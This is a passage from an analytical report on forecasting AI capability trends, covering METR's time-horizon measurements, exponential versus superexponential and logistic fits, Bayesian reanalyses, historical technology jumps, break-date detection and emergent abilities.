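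Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, since specialists might complete long tasks much faster than METR's contractors but have little advantage on short ones. METR answers that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. This only partly answers the objection. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, so if METR overstates the length of the longest tasks tenfold and the shortest not at all, the true range is only 10 doublings and the average doubling time is a third longer than it appears. According to the January note, METR's Tom Cunningham also warns that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

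ErnestScribbler (2026) tested much of this numerically in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using code written almost entirely by AI. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. This counts against Witkin's claim that the times are inflated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. There was no data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, it understated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time could be different.

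Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Witkin notes that in METR's original 2025 study, no AI model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses later data from inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. The difference is probably due in part to comparing different people, since an expert can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Even after adjusting for a full factor of ten, the extrapolated horizons would still be three or four times longer.

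### Newer measurements

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that are estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

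Longer tasks make it easier to find an upper limit for the best models, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is expensive. If METR relies more on estimates instead, its figures for how long the tasks take humans will become noisier.

Scoring open-ended tasks involves human judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These tests cover abilities that automatic scoring misses, but a reviewer's opinion is harder to reproduce than a pass or a fail. They also take more effort to run, and small samples remain a problem. For example, METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities in September.

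METR has also proposed a measure in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. The comparison depends on the cost of human progress, which METR estimated at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR based that estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of their work, and considers it very uncertain.

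## Choosing the shape of the trend

A forecaster with a series of measured time horizons has to decide which curve to extend. The curve may be exponential, superexponential (each doubling takes less time than the last) or saturating (growth slows as the horizon nears a ceiling). These curves can look almost identical over the years with data, yet give dates for reaching a given horizon that are years apart, or no date at all.

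### One starting point, three curves

METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings away. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it will reach that length in about 15 months. Doubling times of three to five months give a range of 11 to 19 months. This range reflects parameter uncertainty, because every estimate in it assumes exponential growth.

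Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Let *d* be the length of the first doubling and *q* the ratio of each doubling to the previous one, here 0.9. The total time for *n* doublings is:

*T* = *d* + *dq* + *dq*² + … + *dq*ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by *q* gives *qT* = *dq* + *dq*² + … + *dq*ⁿ. Subtracting this from the first line cancels everything except the first and last terms, so *T* − *qT* = *d* − *dq*ⁿ, and therefore:

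*T* = *d*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*)

If growth speeds up smoothly, the formula also works for fractions of a doubling. With *d* = 4 and *q* = 0.9, it gives 13 months for the 3.8 doublings.

Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve that starts out doubling every four months and levels off at 1,000 hours, about six months of work. It reaches 167 hours in 16 months, only slightly later than the exponential does.

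Some forecasters use a more distant target, 125 years of full-time work (250,000 hours), as the horizon an AI would need to automate all coding. It is about 14.3 doublings away.

| Curve, starting from 12 hours | Time to 167 hours | Time to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3 months | 11 months | 43 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 15 months | 57 months |
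| Exponential, doubling every 5 months | 19 months | 72 months |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 5% shorter | 14 months | 42 months |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 13 months | 31 months |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 15% shorter | 12 months | 24 months |
| Logistic with a ceiling at 1,000 hours | 16 months | never |

For the month-long task, the doubling time matters more than the shape. All the curves that start with a four-month doubling reach it after 12 to 16 months. For 125 work-years, the shape matters at least as much. That target is 3.8 times as many doublings away, so an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast by 3.8 times as many months. But the logistic curve never reaches the target, and the 10% curve's lead over the exponential grows 13-fold, from 2 months to 26, because its later doublings are the shortest.

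Errors in the starting point matter much less. If the true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, the exponential would reach either target four months later. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a similar example for OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was roughly eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, an AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that, while doubling the time per doubling would add 4.8 years.

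### A horizon that becomes infinite

When *q* is below 1, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time never exceeds *d*/(1 − *q*). In the example the limit is 4/0.1 = 40 months. The curve passes 125 work-years in month 31, and infinitely many further doublings occur in the remaining nine months. The limit is very sensitive to *q*. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the limit is 80 months, and if each is 1% shorter, it is 400 months, or more than 33 years.

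*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that if an AGI could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its time horizon would be infinite, because no task would be long enough to push its success rate below 50%. Its abilities would still have limits. If anyone ever builds such a system, the time horizon of AI systems must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

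However, this argument doesn't establish when the curve will bend upwards. The horizon could grow exponentially for another decade first. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls the argument good, but notes that there is little data on how strongly the curve will bend, and that the AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on this.

### Why the exponential became the default

In its original paper, METR fitted an exponential to 12 frontier models, and the curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line in hours fitted badly, and so did a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The hyperbola's poor fit is only weak evidence against gentler superexponential curves, because in its simplest form a hyperbola makes each doubling take half as long as the one before, a much sharper acceleration than the 10% in the example.

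The paper rejected more flexible curves because 12 data points could not support many parameters. It also acknowledged that the early part of a saturating curve looks very much like an exponential, so without signs of levelling off, nobody can tell whether or when a plateau will come.

A figure of 96% is also easier to achieve than it seems. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. If a horizon triples every year for five years and then grows tenfold a year for two, a single exponential fitted to the yearly values still explains 97% of the variation in their logarithms. The horizon rises so much over the period that almost any steep curve will follow it closely.

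The speed-up since 2024 could lead to very different forecasts. Forecasters who see it as part of a continuing acceleration will expect each doubling to take less time than the last, while those who see it as a single change of pace will extend the new rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

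### Four curves in a Bayesian reanalysis

In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared several shapes for the trend. METR works in two stages, first estimating a horizon for each AI and then fitting a line through them. The reanalysis estimated the horizons and the trend together, so uncertainty about each AI's ability carried through to the trend.

It used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Students differ in ability, while questions differ in difficulty and in discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. With AIs as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, the model is:

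P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the AI's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes, but each task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

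The last part of the model relates an AI's ability to its release date. Ability is on a logarithmic time scale, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The reanalysis used four alternatives: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic curve, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off.

All four fitted about equally well. The test was a leave-one-out score, which estimates how much probability a model would give to each result if it had learned from all the others, and adds up the logarithms. The four totals lay within about 6 points of each other. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will cross two thresholds did not agree nearly so well:

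| Path of ability | One month: mean and 95% interval | 125 years: mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
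| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

(The dates for one month are later than in the worked example, probably because the reanalysis counts calendar hours rather than working hours.)

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one. For the 125-year threshold, the straight line's 95% interval begins a year and a half after the quadratic's mean date. A policymaker who saw only one row of this table would not know about this disagreement. The intervals are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treated METR's human times as exact.

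The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Its Bayesian model started with a prior distribution for that date, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data, and then updated it using METR's data. The updated distribution was practically the same as the prior, which means the data contained almost no information about the date.

Priors therefore strongly influence long-range forecasts, and these priors deserved more scrutiny. AI coding assistants chose them, and the author judged them reasonable but did not test how other priors would change the results.

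The leave-one-out score is also a weak test of the trend. It leaves out one result at a time, so the same AI's results on other tasks remain in the data. Because the model lets each AI deviate from the trend, those other results largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is used for the trend. This partly explains why the curves' scores are so close. A tougher test would leave out all results from the newest AIs and measure how well each curve predicts them.

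Thomas Kwa of METR raised a different objection. The reanalysis had used only data from Time Horizon 1.1, which reaches back a few years, while METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit the earlier period badly, and a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. When the author refitted all four curves to the combined data, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points.

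The refit answered Kwa's objection as far as the scores go. But it also revealed a kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve followed well, which may partly explain why the four curves tied. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later added a curve made of two straight lines, which bent in early 2024 and rose more than seven times as steeply afterwards. When models were weighted by how well they predict, this curve received 64% of the weight against a single straight line, a result Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

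A second claim in the reanalysis was that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, disputed this, and Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Either way, the dispute is about the level of the curve. Under the straight line, the reanalysis's stricter definition of 80% success delays both thresholds by the same 20 months.

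### The case for a plateau

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges that no process can grow forever, but criticizes people who use this as an argument against AI forecasts. Knowing that growth has a ceiling helps a planner only if someone can say where it is.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, could be close. They fitted a single sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had claimed that any such point lay far in the future.

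They also built a model with two components:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The base component is what a model gains from its size and data. The reasoning component is what it gains from being trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, a kind of training that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning component is zero for models without this training. Each component follows its own sigmoid over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes.

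Because the components multiply, their product can look exponential if a new technology takes off just as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of evenly spaced sigmoids. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as successive components flatten, and stops growing after the last one does. In their fit to METR's data, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

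They compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons:

| Curve | Parameters in the trend | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Single sigmoid | 3 | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 6 | 204 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 6 | 2,875 |

The sigmoids fit best, but the last row shows that the comparison is flawed. The double exponential can match METR's curve almost exactly if its reasoning term is close to zero. If both curves had been fitted to minimize squared error, the double exponential's error could not have been noticeably larger than that of METR's curve, yet it is eight times as large.

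The curves were fitted to different criteria. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-component models were fitted to maximise the probability of the observed passes and fails. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, the score used to compare the curves. That score also depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 50% error on GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225.

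Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their own curves have more parameters. Six parameters is a lot to fit to 15 AI models, and only about half of those models provide any information about reasoning. The researchers present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

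Later measurements are well above the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was in June 2025. Its typical error is about five minutes (the square root of 27), so it must pass close to the 2 hours 17 minutes measured for GPT-5, released that August. Its ceiling therefore can't be much above four and a half hours. METR has since estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the change is unlikely to explain a gap of more than threefold.

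The two-component model is harder to judge because it put the plateau after mid-2026, but its forecasts for the period before then were too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, as on METR's original trend, it would have reached about seven hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February. On METR's newer and longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly do about a week of human work, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau at several hours. A plateau at several months of human work would still fit all the measurements so far.

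People who expected rapid growth have also guessed too low. On 14 January, a researcher now at METR made predictions for all of 2026. The next month, the same researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative. *Position*, a later version of the sigmoid paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, a request that remains valid whether or not the plateau occurs.

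### The case for ever-faster growth

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposed the opposite hypothesis, that the acceleration of AI capability is itself increasing. If *C* is capability, the first derivative *C*′ is the speed of progress, the second derivative *C*″ is the acceleration, and the third derivative *C*‴ is the rate of change of the acceleration, which Orban calls the jolt. The paper defines superexponential growth as a positive third derivative.

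This definition is too broad. An ordinary exponential, e^(*kt*) with a positive *k*, has the third derivative *k*³e^(*kt*), which is always positive, so METR's original exponential trend would count as superexponential. Orban does acknowledge that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times.

The paper also contains a better measure, the ratio *C*‴*C*/(*C*′*C*″). This ratio is exactly 1 for any exponential and about 1.3 for the curve in the worked example, on which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. But it would be very hard to tell 1.3 from 1 with real data, because small errors in the measured level become larger errors in the slope and grow again with each further derivative.

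Orban tested a method for detecting jolts on simulated data. With little noise, the method found 95% of the jolts and raised a false alarm in 5% of the series without one. With a lot of noise, it found 85% and raised a false alarm in 15%. If only one series in ten contained a jolt, more than 60% of the alarms in the noisy case would be false.

The paper does not include a test on real AI data, and Orban says that such a test must wait for suitable long-running measurements. It is therefore much weaker evidence about AI progress than the work of Ge and colleagues, who at least tested their curves against measurements that could prove them wrong. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* comes closer to a real test. It concludes that METR's data do not yet give much support to a superexponential curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It argues that the support is stronger with a different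 measure, the task length up to which an AI is as reliable as a person.

### What a good fit can settle

Past data can rule out a curve that fits them poorly, such as a straight line in hours, and a new measurement can rule out a ceiling by exceeding it. Neither can show whether there is a ceiling well above today's horizons or whether the trend will bend later.

Waiting a year or two for more data may not show which curve is right. One year after the 12-hour starting point, the logistic curve in the worked example reaches 89 hours, the exponential 96 and the curve with 10% shorter doublings 125. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a measurement of similar quality could not distinguish the three. After two years the curves reach about 440, 770 and 5,000 hours. Those values are far enough apart to distinguish, but doing so would require tasks that take a person months or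 years, and no task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours.

Longer tasks may also change the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, point out that there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, beyond the current range of tasks. Steady improvement in ability would then look like superexponential growth over a flat stretch and like a plateau over a steep one.

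Someone planning for month-long tasks can use an exponential with a range of doubling times that reflects the uncertainty, since the other shapes move the date by only a few months. For tasks that take 125 work-years, past horizons aren't enough to determine the shape, so the forecaster has to defend it with an argument about what drives AI progress and what could limit it.

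## Detecting and modelling jumps and changes of pace

Forecasters usually fit smooth curves to time horizons, but a discontinuity or a trend break can make those curves inaccurate. An ability can also appear suddenly when AI systems pass a threshold, even if all the factors underlying it have been improving steadily.

One equation covers both a discontinuity (a step) and a trend break (a change of rate). If *H* is the time horizon and the change comes at time *τ*, then:

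before *τ*: log₂ *H* = *a* + *bt*

after *τ*: log₂ *H* = *a* + *bt* + *s* + *c*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *b* is the old rate in doublings a year, *s* is the size of the step in doublings, and *c* is the number of doublings a year that a trend break adds. A step of 2 doublings and a break that adds 2 doublings a year give the same horizon one year after *τ*. Two years after *τ*, the break gives a horizon four times as long as the step does.

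A threshold ability needs a second equation because it concerns a different quantity, such as the share of attempts in which an AI completes a particular cyberattack. That share can stay near zero for years while the horizon grows, then rise quickly.

### How often technologies have jumped

One way to estimate the chance of a jump in AI is to count past jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) does this for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The research group, which last updated the study substantially in 2020, measured each jump by how many years early a new record came:

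size of jump = (new value − last value)/earlier rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 equals 100 years of progress at that rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve of them had at least one jump of a century or more that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, caused these very large jumps. On average, a trend had 0.001 very large jumps per year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade.

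AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its frequencies are not a base rate for technology in general. It describes them as a loose upper bound. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a single point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

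Measuring jumps in years of progress works poorly for a quantity that grows as fast as the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump is about 17 extra doublings, which would take the horizon from one hour to roughly 70 years of full-time work. A jump worth two years of AI progress would be an emergency for a regulator, but the study would not count it. The low frequency of jumps in the study is therefore weak evidence about how often to expect the jumps that matter most to AI policy.

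The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst expected. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that it was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of naval ships. But the growth in ship size had been closer to hyperbolic, and on a hyperbolic trend the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

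Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on what is measured. The first telegraph cable was a huge jump for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. A benchmark that tests one narrow skill is probably more like a product feature than a measure of overall usefulness, so forecasters should expect more jumps in single benchmarks than in AI's economic value.

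Jumps tend to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress, which is perhaps the most useful finding for forecasters. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors was rising by 0.41 degrees a year before it jumped in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider faster progress more likely.

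### Dating a change of pace

Forecasters compare growth rates in different periods to see whether AI progress has already changed speed, which past jumps in ships and bridges can't show. METR did this in January 2026, using both its new task suite and the previous one. The last two columns below apply the new doubling times to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Data from | Doubling time, new suite | Doubling time, old suite | Time to a month-long task | Time to 125 work-years |
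|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 197 days | 196 days | 25 months | 7.7 years |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 165 days | 16 months | 5.1 years |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 109 days | 11 months | 3.5 years |

These periods overlap. The 197-day figure includes the fast recent years, so it overstates the pace of the early ones.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. On the new suite, it gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. It gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024, although that estimate uses the least data.

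A shorter period makes the estimated rate much noisier. If results arrive at regular intervals, halving the period also halves the number of results, and the standard error of the slope rises by a factor of about 2.8. A forecaster who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest slope will tend to overstate the current rate, even if the true rate never changed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an algorithm to estimate when the pace of AI progress changed. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI fitted two line segments that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5.

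A two-segment model always fits the data at least as well as a single line, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise each extra parameter. The two-segment model scored 5.2 points lower on AIC and 3.4 points lower on BIC, where lower is better.

Searching for the break date weakens this result. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when applied to four unrelated dates. Epoch AI's 5,000 dates are equivalent to far fewer separate tests, because neighbouring dates divide the data in almost the same way. But the AIC and BIC calculations included the break date as one ordinary parameter, and a date found by searching can fit noise more easily than an ordinary parameter can. If it counted as three parameters, the advantage on AIC would shrink to 1.2 points, and BIC would favour the single line.

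Epoch AI also repeated the search on resampled data. The 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The analysis did not include a smoothly accelerating curve, which would have no break date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a tougher test. It fitted eight curves to the earliest data, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated this. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted these three best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the acceleration looks like both a step and a trend break.

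Dividing models by type avoids having to search for the date when the pace changed. However, Epoch AI chose this division after reasoning models had succeeded, and nobody could have fitted a trend to them in early 2024. Several accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the division by type. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and reward works best.

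The scale of the index also creates doubt, because equal gains on it need not be equal gains in ability, as Lewis argues of every such measure. Smoothly stretching the scale cannot remove a sharp kink, because it changes the slopes just before and just after the kink by the same factor. But it can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, and 17 data points are too few to show whether the change was sharp or gradual.

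### An alarm for the next acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index and tested whether it could detect an acceleration soon after it began. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every benchmark, so they estimated a capability *C* for each model together with a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark:

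score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. To interpret this number, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's results and found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are apparently 168-hour weeks, so 17 of them equal about 70 working weeks. The conversion magnifies small errors, since a difference of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by about 45%.

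The extrapolation assumes that the pace will not change again. When the researchers extended the trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, it slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

Ho and colleagues' alarm fits two line segments to the capabilities of the leading models and goes off when the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also went off in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one series in ten accelerated and the alarm caught every case, 77% of its warnings would still be false. They therefore recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

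In the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the threshold of 2, so the alarm did not trigger, though it would have at a threshold of 1.9. The date matches Epoch AI's later result but does not independently support it, because the two analyses share a method and much of their data. Epoch AI acknowledges that the alarm tests for a single break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

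A possible second break came at Anthropic in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. The main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have since improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

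The evidence for a change of pace, rather than a single jump, depended on AI models that the public had not seen. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) explains that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. METR's data also included three newer internal models, which were too far above the old trend to fit that reading. An outside forecaster with only the public data could have used the right method and still mistaken a change of pace for a single jump.

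METR's overall judgement was less precise than the fitted interval. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was a doubling of the pace, but that it thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The exact size of the break matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a speed-up below the threshold.

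### Simulating jumps that have not happened yet

A forecaster who expects more jumps but cannot date them can treat them as random events. In a simple jump process, the number of doublings after *t* years is:

doublings = *μt* + *JN*

Here *μ* is the smooth growth in doublings a year, *J* is the size of each jump in doublings, and *N* is the random number of jumps. If jumps arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, *N* follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *n* jumps in *t* years is e^(−*λt*)(*λt*)ⁿ/*n*!.

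As an invented example, suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year, and jumps worth two doublings each happen once every two years on average. Over two years, smooth growth gives six doublings, and the expected number of jumps is one.

| Jumps in two years | Probability | Doublings | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 6 | 64-fold |
| One | 37% | 8 | 256-fold |
| Two or more | 26% | 10 or more | at least 1,024-fold |

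A smooth trend of four doublings a year would match the median growth of 256-fold. But it would leave out the 37% chance of only a quarter as much growth and the 26% chance of at least four times as much. The few runs with many jumps raise the mean to about 1,290-fold, five times the median.

Forecasters can easily count the same jumps twice. Suppose past progress averaged about four doublings a year, three from smooth growth and one from jumps. A line fitted through the data would already include the jumps, so adding random jumps to it would give about five doublings a year, and after two years the typical forecast would be about four times too high. To avoid this, forecasters have to remove past jumps before estimating the smooth rate, which means deciding which surprising results were jumps and which were noise.

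The rate of jumps is hard to estimate because there are so few of them. Two jumps in four years suggest a rate of one every two years, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from one in about 17 years to nearly two a year. The chance of at least one jump in the next two years could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 97%. A simulation that fixes the rate at its best estimate leaves out most of this uncertainty.

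The standard process also assumes that later changes are independent of earlier jumps. AI Impacts' data suggest otherwise, since jumps usually came with changes of rate. A better simulation would let each jump raise *μ* with some probability. That probability is another poorly known parameter, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

### Abilities that appear at a threshold

A jump process treats jumps as unpredictable, but some jumps result from steady trends. The first aircraft in 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range, and when they could make the crossing in 1919, the record crossing speed rose about fourfold at once.

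Grace argues that a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, was predictable. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, while the fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast that the record would jump once a rocket had the range, but they could not have forecast this from past records alone.

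AI researchers have argued about whether language models have thresholds like this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at simple arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. A forecaster extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted continued failure.

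*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method often creates apparent jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 60% to 95%, the score rises from 0.6% to 60%, with most of the increase at the end. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods.

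The reply explains the shape of the curve, but a regulator may still care about the all-or-nothing score, because one wrong command can make a cyberattack fail completely. Partial credit is useful mainly as an early sign, if the forecaster knows which partial measure predicts the full ability.

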